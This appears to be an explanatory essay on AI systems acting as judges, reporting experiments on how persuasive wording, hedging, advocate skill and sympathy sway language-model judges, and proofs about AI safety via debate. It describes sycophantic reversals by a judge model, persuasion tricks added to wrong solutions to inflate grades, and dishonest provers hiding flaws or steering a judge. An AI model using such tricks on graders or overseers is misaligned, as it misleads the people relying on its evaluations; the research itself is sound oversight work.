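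Choosing a model from another company does not reliably solve the problem of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used simple programs that read a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of program, errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of program it rose slightly. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, because the small models made many more mistakes of their own.

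An AI judge can make the same errors as the model it judges. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. The judge's approval is therefore weak corroboration where a check is most needed, on wrong answers that both models would give.

Before treating two models as separate sources, a developer should therefore test them on claims that resemble the disputed ones and have known answers, and count how often both accept the same false claim. With a larger panel, the developer should also count how often all the models accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check for when the answers are unknown. The developer gives both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72.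 If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. The check misses the error if both models accept only the false statement, because their answers are then consistent. In one comparison, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could establish only that at least 11 percent were.

Even models with unrelated errors cannot corroborate each other's conclusions if they rely on the same mistaken evidence. *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot. If a man who looks like the defendant walks past the first camera, he will probably walk past the second, so the second recording adds little. Agreement is similarly weak evidence when one model has seen the other's answer before giving its own, as with the suspects in Garrett's cases who confessed with details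 that the police had supplied.

Suppose the driver left the missing parcel at the wrong house and marked it as delivered. Ten models may all read the tracking page correctly and report that the parcel arrived. A photograph of the doorstep could reveal the mistake, so if one of the models examined it instead, that model could contribute more than the other nine combined.

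## Experiments on language models as judges

A language-model judge that has all the relevant evidence can still make mistakes if it responds to a claim's wording rather than its content. Researchers test for this by giving the judge two versions of a claim and comparing its verdicts. If only the wording differs, then the wording is the cause of any consistent difference in the verdicts. But many experiments also change the content, which may justify a different verdict.

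### Confident and hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that changes how sure an answer sounds while keeping its content fixed. It contains a neutral, a confident and a hedged version of each of 2,000 answers that AI systems gave to factual questions. A confident version might begin "I am confident that" and a hedged one "I'm not sure, but". Five models marked the answers right or wrong: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, and a small and a large version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Each judge also received a reference answer, so it could mark an answer without considering how sure it sounded.

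Most of the judges favored neutral answers over confident ones and penalized hedged answers most. Mock jurors also distrust hedging, but they prefer confidence. The table shows how the two Llama models graded 1,000 answers from GPT-4, of which 844 were right.

| Judge | Wording | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Neutral | 95 | 53 | 42 |
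| Llama-3-8B | Confident | 90 | 38 | 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hedged | 48 | 13 | 35 |
| Llama-3-70B | Neutral | 95 | 32 | 63 |
| Llama-3-70B | Confident | 94 | 26 | 68 |
| Llama-3-70B | Hedged | 92 | 24 | 68 |

Hedging led the smaller model to reject about half of the right answers. The model also rejected many more of the wrong ones, so hedging mainly made it more skeptical, as general warnings do to jurors. Hedging affected the larger model much less. Changes of a few points in the last column could be due to chance, because there were only 156 wrong answers. Human judges in the study judged answers by whether they were correct, however sure they sounded.

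The penalty for hedging could lead a judge to prefer a less accurate source over a more accurate one that admits its doubts. In EMBER, adding hedges to a stronger model's answers switched more than 30 percent of the judges' preferences to a weaker model. But the researchers added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges gave no information about accuracy. When a real witness hedges and there is no reference answer, a judge has some reason to be less sure, so penalizing the hedge may be partly correct.

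### Newer judges

Later models seem to react less to a confident tone. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much assertive wording misled judges on comparisons they had previously got right. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a bias score of 35.3, compared with 11.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

How much an assertive answer sways a language model's verdict also depends on the judging procedure. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and measured how far the probability of a verdict shifted toward it. The shift was at most 2 percentage points under one procedure, 4 to 11 points under a baseline procedure, and 8 to 14 points under a third. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the effect by changing the procedure instead of the model.

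Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge chose the better of two answers. The researchers then changed something that should usually not matter, for example by adding a fake citation, claiming that most people preferred one answer, or rewriting an answer in an angry tone. To avoid mistaking inconsistency for bias, they also sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced.

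Swapping the order of the answers hardly affected the 2026 judges, although this was a well-known weakness of earlier models. But the newer judges were no less biased overall. The median 2026 judge still changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language-model judges but were more biased. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent. Both answers in this test were meant to be correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so the drop does not show that the models accepted false answers. Rewriting the better answer to sound angry or fearful may also have made it less clear.

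Good calibration did not protect these models from bias. A judge's probabilities can match its accuracy on ordinary cases and still be wrong when a party chooses its wording to sway the judge. In most of the tests, the verdicts that flipped were mainly ones the typed decision models had been unsure of, so form may matter most in close cases.

### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

A party that knows a machine will judge its claims may try to manipulate it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write incorrect solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and people checked the solutions. Four GPT models and ten open models from the Qwen and Llama families then scored each solution with and without persuasive language, on a scale from 0 to 5. The mathematics was the same in both versions.

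The researchers tried seven techniques. The table gives results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, each tested on all six benchmarks.

| Technique | Added message | Tests with higher scores (of 24) | Average rise in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer's effort deserves recognition | 23 | 2.3% |
| Consistency | The judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | 3.6% |
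| Identity | The solution fits the judge's commitment to logic | 20 | 2.3% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.5% |
| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to see its merits | 16 | 1.2% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.4% |
| Pity | The writer worked in difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.9% |

The largest rise in these tests was 8 percent, in the scores GPT-3.5 Turbo gave to competition-problem solutions that appealed to consistency. The largest rise in the scores GPT-4o gave was 4.2 percent. But claiming that most people agreed lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6 to 6.5 percent. Combining two techniques raised the scores from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by up to 10.6 percent.

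These effects are small compared with the judges' other errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score rose 8 percent, from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5, but every solution it scored was wrong. A solution with a single mistake may deserve partial credit, but an average near 4 suggests that the judge missed many of the mistakes.

A small effect can still change the outcome of a close comparison. Hwang and colleagues had the same Qwen model compare two sets of solutions to 100 problems. One set won 36 percent of the comparisons before the researchers added appeals to consistency and 42 percent after, although some of that six-point increase could be luck.

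The claim that an expert had checked the solution came from the same source as the solution, so it was not corroboration. A judge should give such a claim no weight unless someone can confirm that the expert exists and approved the work.

### Advocates of unequal skill

In court, one side may have a much better advocate than the other. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters when the judge is a language model. They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Since experienced judges had disagreed about these cases, neither outcome was clearly wrong.

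GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. In each trial, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates. There were 20 judge set-ups, and most of the judge models appeared twice, once with more reasoning and once with less. Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so it would have won about half its trials if argument quality had made no difference.

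Suppose two advocates face each other in n trials, and the first wins m₁ of them and the second m₂. The judge's persuadability for that pair is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. The measure ranges from 0, when each advocate wins half the trials, to 0.5, when one always wins. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate.

Across all pairs of advocates, the judges' average persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Some of this is chance. The formula counts a lead by either advocate, so with about 100 trials per pair, even a judge that decided by coin toss would average about 0.04. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger one won in 63 percent to over 90 percent of trials, depending on the judge. If a party has a 90 percent chance of winning with one advocate and a 10 percent chance with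 the other, the choice of advocate matters more than the merits of the case.

### When low persuadability is a bad sign

A judge could score low on persuadability because it formed its own view of the facts and the law and kept to it, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and chooses more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis used two more tests to separate these possibilities. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they first asked the judges to decide without arguments, then gave them a single argument for the side they had decided against.

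| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most unequal pairing (%) | Verdicts changed by reversing the order (%) | Decisions changed by a one-sided argument (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, more reasoning | 67 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72 | 17 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90 | 16 | 76 |
| Magistral Small | 72 | 38 | 86 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 58 | 82 |

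The first column is for Gemini 3 Pro, which Suttle and Lillis had to replace with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the other two tests.

Gemini Pro and GPT-5-nano have similar results in the first column but not in the others. Gemini rarely changed its decision in response to a one-sided argument, which suggests that the decision didn't depend only on the argument it was given. GPT-5-nano usually did change its decision, and reversing the order of the arguments changed its verdict slightly more than half the time. A developer who chose a judge only for its low persuadability score would have picked GPT-5-nano, but that score probably reflects an inability to compare the arguments.

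Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55 percent of trials when the conversation included its own earlier decision followed by the opposing argument, compared with 11 percent otherwise. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. The tendency has less effect when two parties disagree, because there is no single user to agree with. But it could matter if the losing party can ask an automated adjudicator to reconsider. A copy of the model that has not seen the first decision might be harder to persuade.

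Reversing the order changed 11 percent of verdicts even for the most stable judges, whereas Lukassen and colleagues found that order hardly affected the 2026 judges. The two studies used different models and different kinds of cases. Each of Lukassen and colleagues' pairs contained one answer that was known to be better, while the split appeals were chosen because they were hard. If order matters mostly when the sides are evenly matched, a test on easy cases will underestimate its effect in court.

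### Better arguments or better presentation

A stronger advocate may win by raising points the other missed or by presenting the same points more effectively. Only new points give the judge information that could improve its decision. The main experiment did not hold the arguments' content fixed, so Suttle and Lillis looked for indirect evidence.

The experiment used two sets of arguments. For one set, the advocates had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have helped them catch up. Persuadability was lower with the summary in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 also argued against copies of themselves that had not seen the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but with win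 rates of only 51 to 68 percent. Content therefore had some effect, though apparently a modest one. The true effect may be larger if the advocates had already thought of most of the points in the summary.

Persuadability also tended to be higher for the American cases than for the Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis expected this pattern if legal content matters, because models probably know more American law and so have more to argue about. But the difference between countries was statistically significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons, and each country had only five cases.

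Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. They would have agreed on about 90 by guessing. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently ranked it as the least persuasive. The models may therefore respond to features that lawyers do not consider important.

The number of arguments could be one such feature. The advocate that made more arguments won 59 percent of the time when one version of the small Qwen3 model was the judge, but only 43 to 45 percent when Gemini 3 Pro was. A lawyer who knew which model would decide the case could adjust the number of arguments to suit it.

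The experiment cannot show whether the more persuadable judges made worse decisions, because the cases had no agreed answers. It also had no human judges for comparison, and a good lawyer can presumably sway human judges too.

### Emotional statements and sympathetic defendants

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) studied how defendants' statements affect models acting as jurors. GPT-5.4 generated 500 controversial criminal cases for the JuryBench benchmark, and a practicing lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views. They decided each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences, in which the defendant tried to gain sympathy, justify the act or express remorse.

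The statement made no difference to the severity of the verdict in 68 to 86 percent of decisions, depending on the model. Verdicts became harsher about as often as they became milder, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. Gemini 3 Flash was the most favorable to defendants, with a milder verdict after the statement in 15 percent of decisions and a harsher one in 5 percent. Qwen3's verdict was milder in 11 percent and harsher in 19 percent. Some of these changes may be random, because Wu's rates include changes that would have occurred if the model had simply decided the case again.

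The statements in JuryBench added content, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of their form. In one case, a Gemini juror acquitted a defendant after she explained that she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation. In another, a Claude juror convicted a man of bribery partly because of "his own admission". Both jurors were responding to new information, as a human juror should.

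Wu also had an expert rate each statement for emotional appeal and remorse. Stronger emotional appeals led to milder verdicts from a modest majority of the models and harsher ones from some others, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse made no clear difference for about half of the models.

The match between a defendant's background and the juror's assigned political views had a more consistent effect, and jurors were more lenient toward defendants who resembled them. This may be less worrying than it seems, because the models were told to imitate particular people. An automated adjudicator would not normally be assigned a political identity, although it could have biases of its own.

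Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, isolated the effect of sympathy better and could compare a model with real judges. They repeated an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal against a war crimes conviction. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the court. The judges also received a precedent that supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. Posner and Saran gave similar materials to GPT-4o and ran each of the four combinations of defendant and precedent 25 times.

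The federal judges and GPT-4o differed most clearly when the precedent supported the conviction. The judges upheld the conviction for about 40 percent of the sympathetic defendants and all of the unsympathetic ones. GPT-4o upheld it in 100 percent of runs for the sympathetic defendant and 96 percent for the unsympathetic one. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Like GPT-4o, law students in an earlier version of the experiment had followed precedent and ignored sympathy.

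GPT-4o did not always follow precedent. It upheld the conviction in 98 percent of runs when the precedent supported doing so, and in about 76 percent when the precedent supported overturning it. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may be biased toward upholding decisions. GPT-4o read summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the full texts were too long for it, whereas the judges had the originals.

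The comparison is also limited because it included few judges, and 100 runs of GPT-4o are repeated decisions by one model rather than the decisions of 100 judges. Posner and Saran tried other models, with largely similar results. They point out that a judge might think remorse is evidence of a defendant's state of mind during the crime. If so, the judges' reaction was not entirely a mistake.

Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, but it still treated the two defendants alike. After this instruction, however, precedent no longer affected its decisions. An instruction about one factor can therefore change how much another factor affects a model's decisions, and a developer who tests only the named factor would miss this.

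### Influences that the reasons leave out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, show that a language model's explanation of its decision can omit the effects of style. They searched for details that changed models' decisions without appearing as reasons in the models' written reasoning. In a test with 2,500 loan applications, they changed one feature at a time, such as the tone of the application, and compared the decisions.

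A formal tone raised the approval rate by 3.3 percentage points in Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points in Gemma 3 27B, two open models from Google. Signs of proficiency in English raised it by 3.5 and 4.8 points. The models usually did not cite these features as reasons, even when the feature had changed the decision. The researchers did not find an unmentioned effect of tone in the other five models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but their method does not test every feature on every model.

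An effect of 4 percentage points would change about 40 of every 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who read the reasoning for one rejected application might find a sensible discussion of income and debt, and would see the effect of tone only by comparing the application with a more formal version. Human judges' reasons can be equally incomplete. In Posner and Saran's comparison, for example, the judges' reasons didn't mention sympathy. But a developer can check a model for the effect by running it again on a reworded application.

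### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style. Hwang and colleagues told the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to disregard attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. The instruction weakened some techniques, such as appeals to consistency and pity, but had little effect on appeals to identity and reciprocity.

Asking the same model to reason step by step made the problem worse, because the model often worked the persuasive language into its justification. *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, found that step-by-step reasoning was the most effective single remedy for Claude, GPT-4o and a Llama model on a benchmark with deliberately misleading answers. Hwang and colleagues tested their two remedies on only one model and one set of problems, so the benefit of reasoning may depend on the model or the task.

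Developers can also train a judge to discount style. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples in which the worse answer had an attractive but irrelevant feature, such as an assertive tone. This reduced the judges' biases and largely preserved their general ability. Such training may not help with cues the developers did not think to include.

Correcting for length bias can go wrong if developers assume that every model has the same bias. In *Judging the Judges*, three models preferred answers with added filler, while Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Penalizing length would help with the first three but make Claude's bias worse.

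### Removing style before the judge decides

A developer could instead remove differences in style before the judge sees the statements, as a court can keep inadmissible evidence from a jury. For example, a separate program could rewrite both sides' statements in the same plain language. This could help people who write informally or in a second language, like the loan applicants in Arcuschin and colleagues' test.

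However, a neutral rewrite also removes information about confidence. If a buyer writes "I think I was home all afternoon" and the rewrite is "The buyer was home all afternoon", the judge sees a stronger claim than the buyer made. If a program had removed the hedges, Llama-3-8B would have accepted 95 percent of the right answers instead of 48 percent, but also 53 percent of the wrong ones instead of 13 percent.

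The program could avoid part of this loss by recording the buyer's confidence separately, so that the judge can weigh it against any track record the buyer has. Rewriting can also introduce errors, such as misinterpreting an ambiguous answer or making a confused account seem coherent. As a partial check, a developer could write confident and hedged versions of the same statement and see whether the rewrites differ only in the recorded confidence.

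Swapping the order of the two sides removes much less. The judge decides the case twice, with each side going first once, and the result stands only if the verdicts agree. This leaves the text unchanged, but it doubles the computation and doesn't correct for tone, length or flattery. It also leaves a case undecided when the verdicts conflict, which would have happened in 11 to 58 percent of trials for the judges that Suttle and Lillis tested.

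When the verdicts conflict, the case could be decided against the side with the burden of proof, since a judge whose verdict changes with the order has not found either side clearly stronger. But with a judge as unstable as GPT-5-nano, this rule would decide more than half of the cases. Swapping the order can also reduce accuracy. In *Judging the Judges*, it made three models 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points less accurate on the misleading answers.

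The most thorough way to remove flattery, anger and appeals to pity from what the judge reads is to extract each side's claims into a list. For the missing parcel, the list might record that the seller claims delivery at 2:15 p.m. and cites the tracking page, and that the buyer claims to have been at home. A list would also make it easier to see which claims can be checked.

But a list can separate claims from the reasoning that connects them, and in a legal dispute like Suttle and Lillis's appeals, that reasoning may be the whole argument. A list might also hide contradictions and changes in a witness's story, which mock jurors often discussed and which can be signs of error. The extracting program also has to separate claims from other material, and while leaving out a defendant's remorse, it might also drop the threat that explains why she acted.

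The length of the list could then become a new cue. Some of Suttle and Lillis's judges favored the side with more arguments and others the side with fewer, so a party could gain by splitting or merging its points. Even people disagree about how to count arguments. When two of the project's research assistants counted them in 50 texts, they reached the same number for only one text.

These remedies can be used alongside the original text. A developer could have one copy of the judge decide from the full statements and another from the rewritten or extracted version. If the verdicts differ, either the style of the full statements affected the first verdict or the other version left out something important, and a person could compare the two texts to find out which.

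## Proofs about debate and cross-examination between AI systems

A judge who can't follow a long argument may still be able to check one small step of it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based a procedure on this idea in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The systems learn by playing against each other, and their only goal is to win. The procedure works only if lying in a debate is harder than exposing a lie.

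Suppose one system, the prover, claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million. The correct number is 78,498, but the judge cannot count them all. The prover must also say how many there are below 500,000 and how many above. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and the opposing system, the challenger, says which. The prover then splits that range in half, and so on. After 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

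Irving and colleagues proved that a fairly weak judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE by judging a debate in which both sides play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. Without a debate, the same judge could only confirm answers that come with a short proof.

Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also win by exposing a single flaw in the other's case. Human judges may find this rule unnatural and keep believing an opponent who made a misleading point but also a moving one.

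### Cross-examination of a written calculation

In the primes example, the challenger may have to count the primes itself to know which half contains the error. For harder problems this could be impossible, and the 2018 proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol in which an honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem once. "Honest" here means only that the debater follows the protocol and argues for the correct answer.

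The prover writes out every step of its reasoning. The challenger names one step it says is wrong, along with the earlier steps that step depends on. The judge reads only those steps and checks the disputed one. If it is correct, the prover wins. Otherwise, the challenger wins.

Suppose a builder and a customer dispute a bill with eight items, costing $120, $85, $240, $65, $310, $45, $90 and $155. The correct total is $1,110, but the prover claims $1,130 and writes the following calculation.

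| Line | Prover's calculation | Is the addition correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 + 85 = 205 | Yes |
| 2 | 205 + 240 = 445 | Yes |
| 3 | 445 + 65 = 510 | Yes |
| 4 | 510 + 310 = 840 | No |
| 5 | 840 + 45 = 885 | Yes |
| 6 | 885 + 90 = 975 | Yes |
| 7 | 975 + 155 = 1,130 | Yes |

The challenger adds up the bill itself and names line 4 as the first line that differs from its own. The judge adds 510 from line 3 to 310 from the bill and sees that the sum is not the 840 on line 4. It rejects the prover's total and rules for the challenger without learning the correct total.

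The totals in lines 5 to 7 are also wrong, but each addition is correct, so the prover would win if the challenger named line 5. A prover with a wrong total must have at least one faulty line, because correct additions of the right figures cannot produce a wrong total. An honest prover has no faulty line for the challenger to name.

The theorem extends this reasoning to any calculation a computer can carry out in steps, even if some steps require human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. The judge needs the same number of human judgments however long the calculation is. The judge's remaining work grows in proportion to the length of a single question and the logarithm of the number of steps, so it increases very slowly as the calculation gets longer. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

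In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits, or yes-or-no values, the judge has to read. For a calculation made up of s elementary operations, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. The judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which operation the challenger has named, and three more for that operation's two inputs and its result. That is 13 bits for 1,024 operations and 23 bits for about a million. They also proved that, for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows at most logarithmically with the size of the problem, though this proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

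People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 paper also has a version for judgments that vary. Suppose the prover is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because it estimates that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger objects, the judge asks many people and compares the result with 75 percent. The number of people does not depend on the length of the review, but with the constants in the proof, a single disputed step takes about 20 million judgments, even if errors in individual judgments are not magnified in the final result. The constants were not chosen to minimize this number.

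### Separate copies and separate witnesses

Writing everything down in advance commits the prover to one story. If it had instead stated only that the total was 510 after line 3 and 885 after line 5, and answered questions about the rest, it could always have placed the error in the line the judge wasn't checking. If the judge asked about line 4, the prover could answer 820, which is correct. If the judge asked about line 5, it could say that the line started from 840, which would also look correct.

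Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore let the judge and both debaters question separate copies of a debater, which cannot communicate with each other. The judge can ask one copy for the result of line 4 and another for the starting figure of line 5. If both say 820, line 5 is wrong, because 820 plus 45 is not 885. If both say 840, line 4 is wrong. If they disagree, the judge can tell that the debater lied. Copies of an honest debater can all say 820 and give the correct result for line 5.

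Courts keep witnesses apart for a similar reason. In US federal trials, a party can ask the judge to keep most witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify, so that they cannot adjust their stories to match. In an early example, the biblical story of Susanna, two elders accuse her of committing adultery under a tree. Daniel questions them separately about what kind of tree it was, and one says a mastic while the other says an oak.

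A developer can guarantee that copies of a model have not communicated, whereas human witnesses may have talked for months before anyone separates them. But the copies may still give the same false answer because they run the same program. Their agreement therefore suggests a consistent story but doesn't corroborate it, and the judge still needs a step of the argument to check. Disagreement is easier to interpret between copies than between people, because copies have the same information and differ only through randomness in how they generate answers. Two honest witnesses may disagree because they stood in different places and noticed different things.

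A judge of AI systems can also put each question to a fresh copy of a model that has not seen the previous ones, whereas a court cannot undo a question, even one that leads a witness to change a correct answer. The judge can ask 100 copies politely and another 100 in a hostile tone, and count how many answers change. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activity. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute before a judge.

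### Flaws that neither side can find

The challenger could find the error in the bill because it could redo every addition. But some arguments have a flaw that nobody can locate, even when both debaters know it exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers.

Suppose the prover claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But factoring such a number can be so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty. If only one range contains a factor, the challenger has a 10 percent chance of guessing it. The prover then divides the chosen range into ten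 smaller ones, and the challenger's chance of guessing right three times in a row is 0.1 percent.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in experiments with debate. The 2023 protocol avoids it by requiring the prover to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. But a full list of possible factors would be far too long to write, and even for ordinary tasks this requirement loses much of the efficiency of examining only one part of an argument.

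The 2025 protocol replaces the challenger with an estimator, which doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator estimates how likely they are to be true, individually and in combination. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches a claim that a person can judge. The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and more if the error is larger.

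The estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90 percent chance of containing no factor, while giving zero chance that all ten contain none. The prover can't find the range with the factor, so it will probably pick one without a factor, where the estimator's 90 percent is only 10 points too low. If the prover divides that range into ten in the same way, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains little by hiding a flaw that neither it nor the estimator can find.

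An honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward in this way with computing power comparable to the prover's, but only on average across many questions. The bound on the estimator's work also rises steeply with the number of smaller claims, q, because it includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about a billion for the ten ranges.

An honest prover can lose with a correct argument if the argument depends on too many claims. Suppose it needs 20 claims to be true, and all of them are. An estimator that gives each claim a 97 percent probability is nearly right about every one, but if it treats them as independent, it gives only a 54 percent probability that all 20 are true. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly,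 which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

### Checks that depend on how fragile the argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that doesn't know which papers those are can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim.

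If the prover had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, a single false one would change the result, and a random pick might have only a 2 percent chance of finding it. Li and colleagues measure this fragility as fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 for a two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare majority. The protocol limits this sensitivity in advance, and a prover whose argument exceeds the limit loses, even if its claim is true.

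The sensitivity also determines how many debates are needed. If every claim rests on smaller claims through three levels, each with a sensitivity of 4, one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. An honest prover never loses, so a single loss is conclusive, and about 190 debates would be enough for a 95 percent chance of exposing the false claim. With a sensitivity of 50 at each level, the number would be about 374,000.

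If the prosecution must prove all five elements of a criminal charge, the charge has a sensitivity of 5, because an error about any one element could change the verdict. A chain of 50 inferences that must all hold has a sensitivity of 50.

The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and an honest debater does not have to adapt its strategy to the opponent's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol limited to collecting people's judgments, without examining how they reach them, can do fundamentally better.

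### When honest play is not enough

An honest winning strategy is useful only if the systems learn it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that do not know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it from the rulings. They constructed problems that cooperating debaters can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes but opposing debaters cannot, so the rivalry that is supposed to expose lies can sometimes prevent learning.

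Wrong rulings can cause disproportionately many mistakes during this learning. For any constant d, Lechner and colleagues found problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge rules wrongly k times. By contrast, in ordinary machine learning with corrupted labels, the rate of mistakes can eventually fall to the rate of corrupted labels. The problems Lechner and colleagues found are worst cases, and typical problems may be less sensitive to wrong rulings.

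A debate can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a prover that must show that a bridge is unsafe. It can choose true evidence that also hints that maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked it to assess. If the judge later has to decide who pays for repairs, the first debate may influence that decision.

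In the 2023 protocol for judgments that vary, a prover can do this by shifting each probability it reports by an amount too small for the challenger to object to. The shifts barely affect the prover's chance of winning, but together they can reveal a lot over a long debate. Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger also object to the average shift over many recent steps. By averaging over 100 steps, the challenger could detect a consistent shift about a tenth as large as it could from a single step. This proposal addresses only one way of steering a judge, and it requires the judge to check more steps.

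### One person questioning one model

Most people who use a chatbot have no opposing model to find its mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a person can verify a single model's answer by questioning it, as in a consultancy. Each check must have a known minimum chance, s, of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. The person may also make mistakes, but must carry out each check correctly with a probability of at least c. A false claim then passes n checks with a probability of at most

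(1 − c × s)ⁿ

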